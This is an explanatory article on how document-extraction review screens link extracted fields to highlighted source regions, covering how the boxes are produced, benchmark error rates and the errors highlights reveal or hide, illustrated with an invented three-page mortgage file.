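# Showing reviewers where an extracted value came from: highlighted source regions in document checking

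## What does a source-linked review screen show, and what is the reviewer asked to check?

Document extraction software reads documents such as payslips, bank statements, passports and contracts, and fills in a form with what it finds. Each item on the form is a field, and what the software enters there is the extracted value. In lending, identity checks and other regulated work, a person often checks the form before anyone relies on it. On many review screens, clicking a field shows where its value supposedly came from by opening the page with a coloured rectangle around a word or number. The marked part of the page is the source region, and the on-screen connection between it and the field is a source link. The software stores the rectangle, called a bounding box, as a page number and a set of coordinates.

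### How a page becomes a form

A scan or phone photo of a payslip contains only pixels. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into characters and usually records where each word is on the page. A PDF that comes directly from a payroll system often already contains text. In both cases, the software then has to find the few words that belong in each field.

*Prediction (AI) vs Recognition (OCR)*, a help page from Parashift, which sells extraction software, uses "recognition" for reading the text in a document and "prediction" for choosing a value for each field. Recognition can yield hundreds of pieces of text from one document. The software then finds one or more candidates for each field and puts one in the form, often after converting it to a standard format. For example, a printed "16 October 2022" becomes 2022-10-16, and "12.345,67" becomes 12345.67. An extracted value can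 therefore look different from the printed text even when there is no error.

The software computes a separate confidence score for its output at each step, expressed as a percentage. Recognition confidence refers to whether the characters were read correctly, and prediction confidence to whether they belong in this field. The scores can differ because software can read a number perfectly but put it in the wrong field.

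### Why a person confirms the values

Vendors recommend human review mainly where little else could catch a mistake. The *Document Understanding User Guide* from UiPath, a large automation company, calls the step optional but highly recommended. It recommends review most strongly where the customer needs complete accuracy, where no database holds the same fact, and where no arithmetic check is possible, such as checking that line items add up to a total. A borrower's income often falls into this group because a new lender has no earlier record of it. The guide also says that validation makes the data "100% correct", which is true only if the reviewer catches every error.

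Mortgage lenders also have a legal reason to check extracted values. The US rule *Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling*, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires them to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. They must consider "current or reasonably expected income" and verify the amounts they rely on from third-party records. In the European Union, guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) cover identity checks by banks that take on customers remotely under anti-money-laundering law. Under its *Final Report and Guidelines on the Use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022), a bank that uses OCR on identity documents should make sure the tool captures information accurately and consistently. If poor evidence leaves the result in doubt, the bank should stop and restart the process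 or send the customer to a face-to-face check.

Both texts make the institution responsible for the result, but neither requires a person to confirm every field. A human check is one way to meet that responsibility.

The mortgage trade calls the older way of checking "stare and compare". ICE Mortgage Technology's *The exception-based underwriting playbook* (2026) describes underwriters (the staff who decide whether a loan meets the lender's terms) comparing names, dates and amounts in the documents with the data in the lender's system, across several screens, and tiring as they go. Mortgage Connect (2026), a mortgage services firm, puts a typical loan file at about 600 pages and the average loan system at over 2,500 data fields. Both companies sell alternatives to this work, so they have reason to make it sound bad. Still, finding one number in 600 pages is clearly slow, and a source link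 removes the need to search for it.

### The screen, step by step

Reviewers often see only some of the documents. The document-processing system in AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, for instance, sends a document to a person when a confidence score falls below a threshold, and AWS suggests starting at 80%.

The reviewer then opens a split screen. In UiPath's *Compact Validation Station*, the fields are on the left and a zoomable copy of the document is on the right; other products swap the sides. When the reviewer selects a field, the document view moves to the matching place and highlights it. The form also shows a small image of the value cropped from the page, which UiPath presents as a way for the reviewer to double-check the value in the form. A colour shows the confidence level, from red below 50% to full green at 100%.

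From there the reviewer can mark the value as validated, type over it, or replace it with other words selected on the page. If the document lacks the information, the reviewer can mark the field as missing. Accepting the value is the quickest option. It takes three keystrokes, f and v to validate the value and n to move to the next field.

Mindee's *Review Interface* describes a similar screen, where clicking a field displays its box and clicking a box highlights its field. For longer documents, thumbnails of all the pages run down the side. To correct a value, the reviewer can switch on a tool that copies words from the page into the selected field. If the field is an amount, the tool lets the reviewer pick only numbers. Buttons at the bottom of the form let the reviewer save the reviewed data or reject the document, for example because it is the wrong type or because the reviewer does not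 know how to correct it.

These screens give reviewers access to the whole document, but the link takes them to one place in it, and they can confirm the field without looking at the rest.

### A loan file in three pages

In an invented example, a borrower applies for a mortgage, and the lender's form has a field called "gross monthly income", meaning pay before tax and other deductions. The file has three pages.

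| Page | Document | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payslip | Gross pay 4,250.00; net pay 3,187.50; gross pay for the year to date 29,750.00 |
| 2 | Bank statement | Opening balance 4,250.00 |
| 3 | Letter from the employer | Gross monthly pay cut to 3,400.00 |

The year-to-date figure is seven months' pay at the old rate. The opening balance equals the gross pay by coincidence. The US rule lists all three types of page as possible evidence of income or assets: payroll statements, records from a financial institution and records from an employer.

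Suppose the software enters 4,250.00 and draws its box around the gross pay on page 1. It has copied the digits correctly from the most obvious line of the payslip, but the value is wrong for the loan because the borrower no longer earns that amount. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from US lenders and sets the terms for those purchases. Its *General Income Information* (2026) requires a lender that learns of a move to lower pay to use the lower amount and to establish that this amount is stable and predictable. The examples given are a pending retirement and a new job, but a pay cut by the present employer fits the same wording, so the correct entry is 3,400.00.

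The difference can determine whether the application is approved. Lenders commonly look at the debt-to-income ratio, which is total monthly debt payments divided by total monthly income. If this borrower's debt payments, including the new mortgage, were 1,500.00 a month, the ratio would be about 35% using the payslip figure and about 44% using the letter's.

### Two questions about one value

A reviewer looking at 4,250.00 and its box can check whether the value matches the box and whether it is the right value for the field. A glance is enough to confirm that it matches. But it is the wrong value for the field, and the reviewer can't tell that from the box alone. They also need to read page 3 and have some knowledge of what the lender means by the field.

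Some mistakes show up under either question. If the software had misread the payslip and written 4,260.00, the reviewer could catch the error by comparing the value with the box. If it had written 3,187.50 and drawn the box around the net pay, the two would match, and the reviewer would have to read the label next to the number to see the problem. A correct value can also fail the match, as it would if the field held the right income, 3,400.00, but the box was around the payslip's gross pay.

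Vendors differ in what they ask the reviewer to check. ABBYY's *Manually reviewing documents* has the reviewer compare every field in the form with the values on the document image, which is mostly a check for a match, and UiPath's crop supports the same comparison. Parashift's *manually validate extracted data*, which describes a test version of the company's review screen, most clearly separates this check from a second one. When recognition confidence is below 95%, the reviewer sees a warning to confirm that the value matches the document. When prediction confidence is below a threshold set by the customer, the reviewer sees a different warning, to check that the value is the correct one.

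This design is sensible, but whether a reviewer is asked to check a field depends partly on the software's own scores. Fields that clear the thresholds turn grey so that they don't draw attention, and the Enter key skips them. A crisply printed 4,250.00 beside the words "gross pay" could well clear both thresholds, and the reviewer of the loan file would then get neither warning.

The right answer also depends on how the lender has defined the field. If the form asked for "gross pay on the latest payslip", 4,250.00 would be correct and someone else would deal with the letter. A lender could deliberately split the work this way, with a clerk confirming matches and an underwriter deciding the income. That seems reasonable as long as the underwriter reads the letter and does not assume from a ticked field that someone has already considered it.

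### What the link might do to the check

Linking each value to its source is expected to make checking faster. A reviewer who doubts a number would otherwise have to search the document for it, and under time pressure may not bother. If one click shows the source, reviewers should check more values and have more time for the hard ones. Nutrient, a vendor of document software, gives the example of a field for total gross income. The correct value is $3,450, but the software returns $6,500 from the neighbouring column for total assets, with a high confidence score. A reviewer who sees only the number and the score has little reason to object. Nutrient argues that highlighting the source in the assets column makes the error immediately visible.

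That is a sales illustration with no measurements behind it, though the mechanism is plausible. It relies on the reviewer reading the column heading as well as the digits. If the screen crops the image closely around the number, the reviewer sees only the same $6,500 in the form and the picture. The example is also an easy one, because the evidence of the mistake is on the same page as the box. The loan file would be just as easy if the software had boxed the opening balance on page 2, since a bank balance is clearly not a salary. The mistake is harder to notice when the box is on the payslip's gross pay, because a careful reviewer would expect the highlight there.

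The rival expectation starts from that last case. Confirming a match is quick, feels like checking, and nearly always succeeds, so a reviewer with a long queue may come to treat it as the whole job and stop doing the reading that the box was meant to support. On this view, the reviewer of the loan file sees 4,250.00 twice, accepts it, and never opens page 3. A reviewer without a link might have come across the letter while searching for the income, but could equally have found the payslip first and stopped there.

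The disagreement is therefore mainly about what reviewers do with the effort the link saves them. They may spend it checking labels, other pages and the meaning of the field, or they may move on to the next field. Their choice could depend on whether they get a link to the full page or a crop showing a few digits.

Research on people and automation has two terms for the risk in this kind of review, overreliance and automation bias, which writers often use interchangeably. Overreliance is a result: a person accepts a machine's output when it is wrong, as when a reviewer confirms an income of 4,250.00 that should be 3,400.00. Anyone who knows the right values can count these errors. Automation bias is a person's tendency to let the machine's output replace looking and thinking they would otherwise have done. It is one of several causes of overreliance. A reviewer who reads the employer's letter,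 wrongly concludes that the pay cut does not apply to this loan and keeps 4,250.00 has accepted a wrong value without any automation bias. Automation bias can also occur without overreliance, which is harder to spot. A reviewer who confirms every field without looking makes no errors as long as the software is right, and the records of those reviews look the same as a careful colleague's.

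## How does the software choose the region, and how often is it wrong?

Some programs pick a region of the page and copy the value from it. Others produce the value first and then look for a region to highlight, which may contain text that had nothing to do with the value. The reviewer can't tell which method the program used, because the highlight looks the same either way.

### Joining word positions

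The simplest method reuses the word positions that OCR records. Content Understanding, a document service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, returns each word with a confidence score and a position. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, one word's position is a string of nine numbers: the page number, then the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the word's four corners.

Suppose the software identifies two neighbouring words, "Harbour" and "Logistics", as the employer's name. It already has the positions of both words, so it doesn't need to search for them. It draws a box from the leftmost edge of either word to the rightmost, and from the highest edge to the lowest. If the name breaks across two lines, this rule gives a large rectangle that includes other text. Keeping a separate box for each word avoids this, and Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues (2025) did so in *BoundingDocs*, a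 dataset of questions about business documents.

A box made by joining the selected words shows where the characters came from, even if the software selected the wrong words. If it took the net pay by mistake, for example, the box is around the net pay.

Azure also attaches a position to each completed field. Microsoft's *Content Analyzers*, a reference for programmers, lists it as the field's "source", next to the confidence score. Customers have to switch this on, and a Microsoft support answer says it also covers fields whose values the service generates, such as a one-line summary of a contract's termination terms. If a generated value doesn't appear in the document, there are no words to join, and the box can only mark text that supports the value. When Microsoft (2026) released ready-made extractors for more US tax forms in August, it pointed developers to a tool for reviewing values,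 boxes and confidence scores before they put the extractors to use.

### Searching for the value afterwards

A large language model (LLM) can read a document's text and answer a question about income with "4,250.00", but that answer doesn't include the number's position in the document. Other software has to search the document for the same string to draw a box around it.

LangExtract, which Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents as an extraction library powered by its Gemini models, works this way. It finds a character position in the text, and a review screen can then look up the box of the word at that position. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, which documents a third-party port of the library, describes four steps:

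1. The software tries to place the whole list of extracted strings in the text, keeping them in order and without overlaps. If the same name occurs twice in the list, each copy gets its own place.
2. For each string left over, it scans for the same run of words, ignoring capitals, and takes the first occurrence.
3. If there is none, it can accept a partial match that begins with the string's first word.
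4. If that also fails, it looks for a stretch of text with enough of the same words in the same order, close enough together.

A string that fails every step gets no position, and the LangExtract guide suggests filtering such results out. This can happen when the model copies something from the examples in its instructions instead of from the document.

In the invented loan file, 4,250.00 appears twice, as the gross pay on page 1 and as the opening bank balance on page 2. A search that takes the first exact match would put the box in these places:

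| Value in the income field | Where the software really got it | Where the search puts the box |
|---|---|---|
| 4,250.00 | Gross pay on the payslip | Gross pay, page 1 |
| 4,250.00 | Opening balance on the bank statement | Gross pay, page 1 |
| 4,250.00 | Year-to-date pay of 29,750.00 divided by seven | Gross pay, page 1 |
| 3,187.50 | Net pay on the payslip | Net pay, page 1 |
| 3,400.00 | The employer's letter | New salary, page 3 |
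| 3,500.00 | Nowhere (the model made it up) | No box |

If the software mistakes the bank balance for the salary, the search here hides that serious error by putting the box on the payslip. Page order can also put the box for a correct value in the wrong place. If the borrower uploads the bank statement before the payslip, the first match for a correctly copied gross pay is the opening balance. LangExtract's ordering step would help if the model listed its extractions in document order. If the model listed the income first, the income and the opening balance would swap boxes.

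To reduce these errors, the software can record more than one location for a field. Mindee's *Polygons (Bounding Boxes)* allows this when a field appears more than once or on more than one page. Showing both places would at least let the reviewer see that the number occurs twice. The search also has to allow for dates and amounts that the software has converted to a standard format, which may not exactly match the text on the page.

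### What a match found by searching is worth

An exact search returns a region only if the text there equals the extracted value, so the text in the box always matches the value, even when the value is wrong. For example, the payslip has three amounts on it, and any of them would get a matching box if the software entered it as the borrower's income.

An observation supports a belief to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. A reviewer may wonder whether 3,187.50 is the gross pay or another number on the page, such as the net pay. The probability of seeing a matching box is 1 in both cases, so the match gives no reason to favour either.

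The software sometimes invents values. If it invents an income of 3,500.00 and that number isn't in the file, the search finds nothing to box, and the missing box is a good reason for the reviewer to look harder. A successful search is evidence that the number occurs somewhere in the file, but the software may still have picked the wrong number.

The reviewer can also catch OCR errors, because the search runs on the OCR text while the reviewer looks at the picture. If OCR misread a gross pay of 4,250.00 as 4,260.00, the search would match the wrong number and box it, but the reviewer would see 4,250.00 inside the box. The label beside the box gives the reviewer further evidence, since the search never used it.

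If the software chooses a region first and copies the value from it, the two will also always match, though the region at least shows which number the software took. A box is independent evidence of the value only if something finds the region without knowing the value. For example, a second program could receive only the question "where is the gross monthly income?" and return a place on the page. If that place contained a different number, the reviewer would have reason to doubt the extracted value.

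### Asking the model to point to its source

The software can also ask the model where the value is instead of searching for it. One way is to divide the document into numbered pieces before the model sees it. The model returns an answer and the number of a piece, and the software looks up the box for that piece. The model doesn't have to measure anything, and it can tell the two copies of 4,250.00 apart because they are in pieces with different numbers. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) mentions DLaVA, an earlier system that labels the text regions on a page this way.

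The model can still name the wrong piece. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested this by giving three models a question, the answer and the full text with numbered sentences, and asking which sentences the answer came from. A model then answered the same question using only those sentences. It gave the same answer in 74% of cases when GPT-4o had chosen the sentences, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, averaged over five sets of 500 questions. On the set made from contracts, the figures were 71%, 59% and 55%. These models are old by now, and current ones probably do better.

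Lin and colleagues instead keep only sentences that pass the test. Their software searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, and stops when removing any one of them would change it. They report that this costs about as much as asking the original question. The method rules out a region that doesn't support the answer, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the region does support. In the loan file, the payslip line alone reproduces the wrong income, 4,250.00, so the employer's letter would drop out of the set.

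A model can also generate the box coordinates itself. *Identify, Locate, Link* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to do this on forms. The model takes the page image as input, without separate OCR, and outputs a sequence containing the text of each label and value, four numbers for each box, and links from labels to values. The coordinates run from 0 to 500 across the page. On A4, each horizontal step is about 0.4 millimetres, which is fine enough to box a single word.

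When the model writes both the value and the box's coordinates, nothing forces the two to correspond. It can write "4,250.00" correctly and put the box on an empty margin. This is a weakness, but because a mismatch is possible, a match between the value and the boxed text is some evidence that the value is correct. The evidence isn't fully independent, since a model that mistakes net pay for gross pay will probably write the net pay and box it too.

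The last method is to have the model quote its evidence. In Liu and colleagues' version, the model writes an answer and copies one or more supporting passages word for word from the document. Software called a layout parser has already divided the document into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and figures. Another model turns each quote and a picture of each block into a list of numbers, with similar content getting similar lists. The software then matches quotes to blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using no block twice. It ignores any page numbers the first model gives because they proved unreliable.

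Quoting should handle repeated numbers better than a search for the bare amount, because a quote can contain more than the value. For example, "Gross pay 4,250.00" fits the payslip much better than the bank statement. However, the matching step always returns a block, even for a quote the model invented. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the similarity score to decide when to show no region.

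### How researchers score a box

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the software's box with a reference box:

IoU = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

The overlap score between two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if it scores at least 0.5, although Gurbuz and colleagues required 0.7.

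This test is strict for small boxes. Suppose the reference box around a number is 80 pixels wide and 20 high, and the software's box is the same size but 7 pixels too low. The overlap is 80 × 13 = 1,040 pixels and the combined area is 2,160, so the IoU is 0.48 and the box fails. A reviewer would still see immediately which number the box marked. A box around the whole payslip row would also fail, even though it might be more useful than a tight one because it includes the label.

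Scoring the text alone has the opposite fault of missing location errors. Gurbuz and colleagues give the example of a model that reads the label "Name" correctly but places it 200 pixels from its true position. A text-only test counts that result as correct.

Many papers score the software's boxes with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the software's boxes that are right, with recall (R), the share of the reference boxes that the software found. The formula is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), and papers usually report the result out of 100.

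### Error rates on plain fields

The *BoundingDocs* dataset is fairly close to form filling. It combines public collections of invoices, contracts, forms and receipts, and its answers are short strings that appear in the document. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025) used a later version with about 249,000 questions on 48,000 documents. They asked three vision-language models (LLMs that also take images) to return each answer with its coordinates.

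The models answered well but were very poor at locating their answers on the page. Claude Sonnet 4's answers scored 0.74 for similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its boxes had an average IoU of 0.03. The two smaller models had IoU scores between 0.01 and 0.05. Chen and colleagues also gave the smaller models the coordinates of the words on the page, but this barely helped.

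Searching the OCR text for the model's answer, or for its first word if the full answer wasn't there, did far better. It raised average IoU to 0.41 for one of the small models and 0.49 for the other. A separate program trained to predict boxes reached only 0.18 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues say that the search benefits from the data, because the answers are always printed in the document. The reference positions in *BoundingDocs* come from Amazon's OCR service, and the search ran on the OCR text supplied with the dataset. Both therefore used the same word boxes, which probably also helped the search.

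On printed values, searching gave the best boxes in the study, but its matches are also the weakest evidence of whether the value is right.

A more recent test, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), covers commercial extraction tools. It ran 14 systems on 370 business documents, including wage statements and mortgage closing disclosures, in June and July 2026. The authors work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranked first. The test gave credit for a location only if the extracted value was also correct. The page score required the right page, and the word score required a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

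| System | Page F1 | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 84.9 | 46.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 71.7 | 43.3 |
| Extend Max Context | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Datalab | 48.5 | 2.0 |

The winning system scored 95.6 for the values themselves across all the documents. So it usually had the right value, mostly found the right page, and drew an acceptable box less than half the time. General-purpose models and coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used as agents, scored zero for location because they return no evidence unless asked. Their scores therefore don't measure how well they could locate a value if asked.

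The word scores don't measure what share of boxes would mislead a reviewer. A slightly oversized box fails the test, as does a box around the wrong number, and F1 doesn't distinguish between them. For the scanned forms, one extraction system proposed each reference box and a person accepted, edited or redrew it, which may favour systems that draw boxes in the same style. Still, Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the wrong occurrence of a value as a typical failure in long documents. They also say that dense forms repeat dates and amounts in the same format, which makes it easy to put a plausible value in the wrong field. A reviewer sent to the right page may still have to choose between several similar numbers.

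### Error rates on harder questions

The most detailed evidence on wrong regions comes from questions that require more than reading a form field. In *CiteVQA* (May 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues collected 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average 41 pages. About a quarter of the questions involve a single kind of fact retrieval, and the others involve combining passages, reading charts or calculating. The model has to answer each question and give coordinates for the paragraphs, tables or figures that support the answer.

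To decide which evidence was essential, Ma and colleagues covered up one piece at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. If it couldn't, they marked the piece as crucial. Their main measure is strict attributed accuracy (SAA). Another model grades the answer and the relevance of the cited regions from 0 to 5, and a response passes if

- the answer gets at least 4, and
- either the regions get at least 4 for relevance, or they include at least 60% of the crucial evidence at an IoU of 0.5.

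The relevance route means that a model can pass by citing a different passage that also supports its answer. SAA is the percentage of responses that pass. These are the overall results for some of the 20 models:

| Model | Average answer score | SAA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
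| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

A model's accuracy with answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy with regions. GPT-5.4 gave the best answers of the 20 models but came third on the strict measure. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well but passed that measure on fewer than one question in five.

Ma and colleagues call a right answer with a wrong source region an attribution hallucination. It is tempting to subtract 59.0 from 87.1 and say that GPT-5.4 does this 28% of the time, but the two columns measure different things. The answer score is an average of grades, rescaled to 100, and SAA is a pass rate. Liu and colleagues later defined the rate properly:

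attribution hallucination rate = responses with a good answer that fail SAA ÷ all responses with a good answer

A "good answer" here is one graded 4 or 5.

Ma and colleagues sorted the models' failures into four groups. Cases where a model found the right evidence but drew the box imprecisely made up only 1.0% to 5.0%, depending on the model. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong item on the page accounted for 34.8% to 51.7%, and the remaining failures had wrong answers. This benchmark uses whole paragraphs and tables as its regions, though, so small errors in drawing the box matter less than they do for a box around one number.

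Scores on this kind of test go out of date quickly. Gemini-2.5-Pro passed 47.0% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview passed 76.0%. Models released since May 2026 may well do better. The lower scores are more of a concern for a lender that runs an open model on its own machines, perhaps to keep borrowers' documents in-house.

Liu and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether the open models couldn't locate their evidence or just couldn't express its location as coordinates. They gave six open models 719 of the single-document questions, with the same pages, under two sets of instructions. One asked for coordinates and the other for quotes, which were then matched to blocks. With coordinates, between 82% and 97% of good answers came with failed evidence. With quotes, the rate fell to between 39% and 65%. Answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models.

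Controls tested whether part of that gain came from the added software. Replacing each coordinate box with the block that overlapped it most on the same page raised the share of crucial evidence found only a little, to between 5% and 24%, compared with 25% to 45% for quotes. Searching the blocks with the question alone found 23% to 29%. Searching with the question and the model's own answer found 33% to 43%, and beat quoting for three of the six models.

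The last control, a form of searching for the answer after the model has given it, with the question added as context, does about as well as asking the model for its evidence. Reviewers may therefore learn little from a well-placed box about how the model reached its answer.

Even with quoting, at least 39% of good answers lacked adequate evidence. Training one small model to quote better lowered the rate to 28%, but the model then cited 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1, and a smaller share of them were right. Reviewers would therefore have more boxes to look at for each value. Most of the documents had usable digital text, so the results may not hold for poor scans.

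De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, published in September, produced a much larger test, with about 296,000 questions on single pages. They found the reference regions automatically by masking. The method starts from perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text. If the answer has N tokens (words or parts of words), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token))

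where P(token) is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the page and the tokens before it. The software covers one region at a time and calculates

attribution score = log(perplexity with the region covered) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Suppose the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 when it sees the whole page. The log perplexity is then about 0.16. If covering the salary table reduces the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the log perplexity rises to about 1.41, and the table's score is the increase, 1.25. Covering the company logo would barely change the probabilities, so the logo would score near zero. The region with the highest score becomes the reference.

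Masking works poorly when the answer appears twice. If a page prints 4,250.00 in two places, covering one leaves the other visible, so neither region gets a high score. De Grandis and colleagues therefore discard questions where the best score is below 0.1 or is less than 0.1 above the next-best region's score. After this filtering, the automatic choice agreed with human annotators up to 99% of the time on the better sources. The filtering makes the test cleaner, but it also removes many of the repeated values that cause trouble in a loan file.

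Even so, most models were poor at locating the source of their answers. On the test's scanned business documents, Qwen3-VL-32B got 73% of answers right, with a box F1 of 42. The 8-billion-parameter model from the same family got 68% right, with a box F1 of 15. Training on the new data raised the smaller model's box F1 to 75 but made its answers somewhat less accurate. Models can therefore be trained to locate sources, but a lender shouldn't assume that a general-purpose model can do it.

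*DocAttriBench* also includes a task close to the independent check described earlier, in which the model receives only the question and must return a region. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged an F1 of 44 on this task and 47 when it also received the right answer. The best specially trained model scored 62 without the answer and 68 with it. Finding the region is thus only a little harder without the answer, but an independent check with that error rate would raise many false alarms.

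### A region can support the value without being its source

All of these scores measure whether the region supports the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a source supports an answer from whether the model used that source. They study systems that retrieve text documents and then answer with citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that the model received and that had a causal effect on the statement.

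Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for Germany's capital. The model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then look for a document that says so. The citation is correct, since the document supports the answer, but the model would have said Berlin anyway. They call this post-rationalisation. Inspecting the citation can't reveal it, because a model that relied on the document would produce the same output. They describe citations added in a separate step after the answer as unfaithful by design, and a box found by searching for the extracted value is a citation of this kind.

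Their experiment used Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. They took phrases that the model had cited in its answers, typically two to four tokens long, and pasted them into other documents where they made no sense. Then they asked the questions again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Apparently, the model often cited a document just because it contained the words and was on the right subject.

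These results come from one older model answering general-knowledge questions, and a model that read the altered document but misjudged it would produce the same citation. The results are suggestive but don't provide a rate for payslips. A borrower's income is also less likely than the capital of Germany to be in a model's training data. But the same problem can occur within a file, without outside knowledge. The model can calculate 4,250.00 from the year-to-date pay, or take it from the bank statement, and then cite the gross pay line because the number is there.

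That may not matter much to a reviewer who only wants to confirm the gross pay on the payslip, because the region supports the value and the reviewer can read it. Faithfulness becomes important when someone treats the box as a sign of what the software took into account. For instance, a box added to the employer's letter after the value was extracted doesn't show that the software noticed the pay cut and applied it, though a reviewer could easily assume so.

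A more direct test would be to cover the region and run the extraction again. If the income field is still 4,250.00 with the gross pay line hidden, the software didn't need that line. That could easily happen in this loan file, because the opening balance and the year-to-date pay would both still be visible. If the value changes, the line had an effect, though the software could still be wrong to rely on it.

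## Which errors can a highlight reveal, and which can it hide?

A reviewer who looks only inside the highlighted box can check only whether the extracted value matches the text there. The value and the region can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The region is right if it contains the information that determines the field's correct value. In the invented loan file, that information is the new salary of 3,400.00 in the employer's letter on page 3.

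| Value | Region | Example | What this reviewer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,400.00, with the box on the letter's new salary | The value is right (true) |
| Right | Wrong | 3,400.00, with the box on the payslip's gross pay | The value is wrong (false) |
| Wrong | Right | 3,900.00, with the box on the letter's new salary | The value is wrong (true) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4,250.00, with the box on the payslip's gross pay | The value is right (false) |

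The false alarm in the second row can introduce an error, because a reviewer who trusts the page over the form may replace the correct 3,400.00 with 4,250.00. If the wrong region happens to contain the right number, as in some attribution hallucinations, the reviewer sees no mismatch and accepts a correct value based on the wrong region.

A mismatch can also lead to a poor correction. Suppose the software puts the box on the gross pay but misreads the figure as 4,260.00. The reviewer spots the wrong digit and types 4,250.00. The field now matches the gross pay on the payslip, but the income is still wrong, and the file looks carefully checked.

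A reviewer who compares each extracted value with the highlighted text can miss a wrong value only if the highlight is in the wrong place, or if the correct value isn't printed anywhere and has to be calculated. But wrong values and wrong highlights tend to occur together, because most software highlights the text it copied or searched for.

### The right place, copied wrongly

The employer's letter complicates every example, so suppose for now that there was no pay cut and the correct income is 4,250.00. The misread 4,260.00 is then a transcription error. A box reveals this kind of error best because the reviewer can see it without knowing anything about lending.

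*UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from business and public documents, includes an example of a model reading a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on receipts, tickets and hotel bills, and found that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, confused 1 with 7 in invoice numbers even after they had trained it for the task. A misplaced decimal point in an income may look odd by itself, but a wrong digit in an invoice or account number looks as plausible as the right one. Comparing the number with the image may be the reviewer's only way to notice the error.

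The reviewer has to see the image to catch an OCR misreading. Some screens show the source as a snippet of text, and if that text comes from OCR, it contains the same misreading as the field, so the reviewer would compare 4,260.00 with 4,260.00 and find nothing wrong.

### Copied correctly from the wrong place

Entering the net pay, 3,187.50, as the gross pay is a selection error, and a reviewer can detect it only from the label beside the number. Ji and colleagues describe the same mistake on a business document, where a model entered the net total as the gross amount. In another of their examples, a model was asked for an address and extracted a nearby line instead.

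An extracted value can appear on the page and still be wrong. Ji and colleagues tested models on computer-generated receipts, forms, invoices and contracts, and counted a value as "faithful" if they could find it in the document's OCR text. Models with similar rates of faithful values differed substantially in accuracy, which Ji and colleagues attribute partly to models choosing the wrong item among several candidates. A highlighting tool that searches for the extracted value applies much the same test before it draws a box.

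The label beside a value can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a hotel bill that the guest had already paid, with a line reading "Total Balance Due: $0.00". When asked for the total, Qwen3-VL-4B without extra training returned 0.00 instead of 79.33, the cost of the stay. A reviewer would see the word "total" beside a matching number, and to catch the error would have to know that "total" meant the amount charged, not the amount still owed.

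In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) used software to extract fields such as the study period from public-health papers. The software sometimes returned the paper's submission or acceptance date instead. A crop of the date alone would look fine, but a reviewer who saw the whole line would probably catch the error, because journals usually print such dates after a word like "received" or "accepted".

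In other cases the reviewer has to look further than the nearest label. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) used the models to extract data from papers on patients who had knee ligament surgery twice. The models often attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation. Similarly, when two borrowers apply for a loan together, both of their payslips have a line called "gross pay", and the reviewer must read the name at the top of the page to know whose income it is.

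Selection errors are more likely when software turns a form into a single run of text and loses each value's position on the page. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a comparison of models on noisy forms and receipts, describes values paired with the wrong labels after this step. It also describes confusion between repeated amounts on receipts, but gives no counts for either problem.

### The right number with the wrong meaning

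A number can come from the right line and still be wrong because the software mishandled its format, sign, currency or period. The highlighted box can help reviewers catch some of these errors if it is large enough.

Dates are a common problem. The printed date 02/03/24 can mean 2 March or 3 February, and Wang and colleagues found models swapping the day and month. If the field shows 2024-02-03, a reviewer used to American dates will accept it at once. The highlight shows only the ambiguous original, so the reviewer also needs to know which country the document comes from, perhaps from an address at the top.

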